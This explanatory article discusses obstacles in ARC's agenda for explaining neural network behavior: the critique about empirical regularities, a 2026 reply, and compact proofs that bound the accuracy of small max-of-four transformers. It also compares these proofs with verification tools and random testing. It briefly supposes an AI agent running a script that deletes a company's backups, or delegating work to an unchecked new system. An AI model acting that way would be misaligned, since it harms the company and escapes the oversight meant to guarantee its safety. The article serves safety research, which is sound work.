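David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote the series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* after becoming skeptical of the program. The center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends the series. Matolcsi worries most about what the post calls empirical regularities. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing in its weights can explain those events. An explanation of the model's behavior must therefore accept some facts as given. But if it may also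 accept as given that the model behaves well whenever asked, it explains nothing that matters for safety.

In 2026 a researcher who had returned to the center replied in the discussion that the center had changed its position. It now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to take facts as given only when they describe an unknown input distribution. These facts should be as simple as possible, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". By contrast, the fact that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself.

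This distinction is clearer, but nobody has tested it on a trained network. In an earlier reply, another participant from the center conceded that any realistic application has to deal with empirical regularities, because the models learn from real data. The participant had found only one exception, estimating the probability of a formally defined event under a formally defined distribution, and did not find it especially compelling.

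Matolcsi also asks how an explanation of the model could cover the tools it uses. Whether a script deletes the backups depends on the company's file system as well as on the agent. The 2026 reply proposes training a separate model to predict such facts. It accepts that if the agent delegates the job to a new AI system, the method gives no assurance about that system.

### Proofs about particular networks

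A formal proof avoids most of these philosophical questions, and researchers have proved limits on the average performance of small trained networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes 151 one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has about 8,300 weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy the number that gets the most.

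Running a network on all 17 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the mechanism to check fewer cases, and proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3% with about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer. With about 2²¹ operations, the proven minimum fell to 70.2%.

The 95.3% bound applies to a particular trained network over its whole input distribution and has no unknown constants. But it allows a failure rate of up to 4.7%, almost 60 times the actual rate. About 62 random tests without a failure would give the same upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. For an agent that must almost never delete backups, the bounds from this proof technique would have to be many orders of magnitude tighter.

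Proofs give loose bounds because of the parts of the network that nobody understands. A proof has to allow for the worst way the small errors in these parts could combine, and this worst case grows quickly over several components. The center's estimators instead treat unexplained parts as unrelated to each other. This makes the estimates much tighter, but they can be badly wrong if training has made those parts work together.

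Later work extended compact proofs to networks trained on modular addition and other group operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck for larger models is that researchers write the proofs by hand. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead certifies what attention components do in a neighborhood of an input, and reaches four layers on a synthetic transformer. It notes that complete verification methods scale poorly to attention layers. Standard verification tools have a wider range of test problems, and their 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

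| Method | Strength of claim | Cost | Networks reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification tools | Proof for every input in a region | Rises steeply with network size | Scale poorly to attention layers |
| Compact proofs | Proven average accuracy over all inputs | 2²⁵ operations for a 95.3% bound | Trained one-layer transformer, 8,300 weights |
| Cumulant propagation | Estimate without a proven error | About 10¹² operations with third cumulants | Random MLP, 17 million weights |
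| Random testing | Failure rate below about 3/N, with 95% confidence | N runs of the network | Any network that someone can run |
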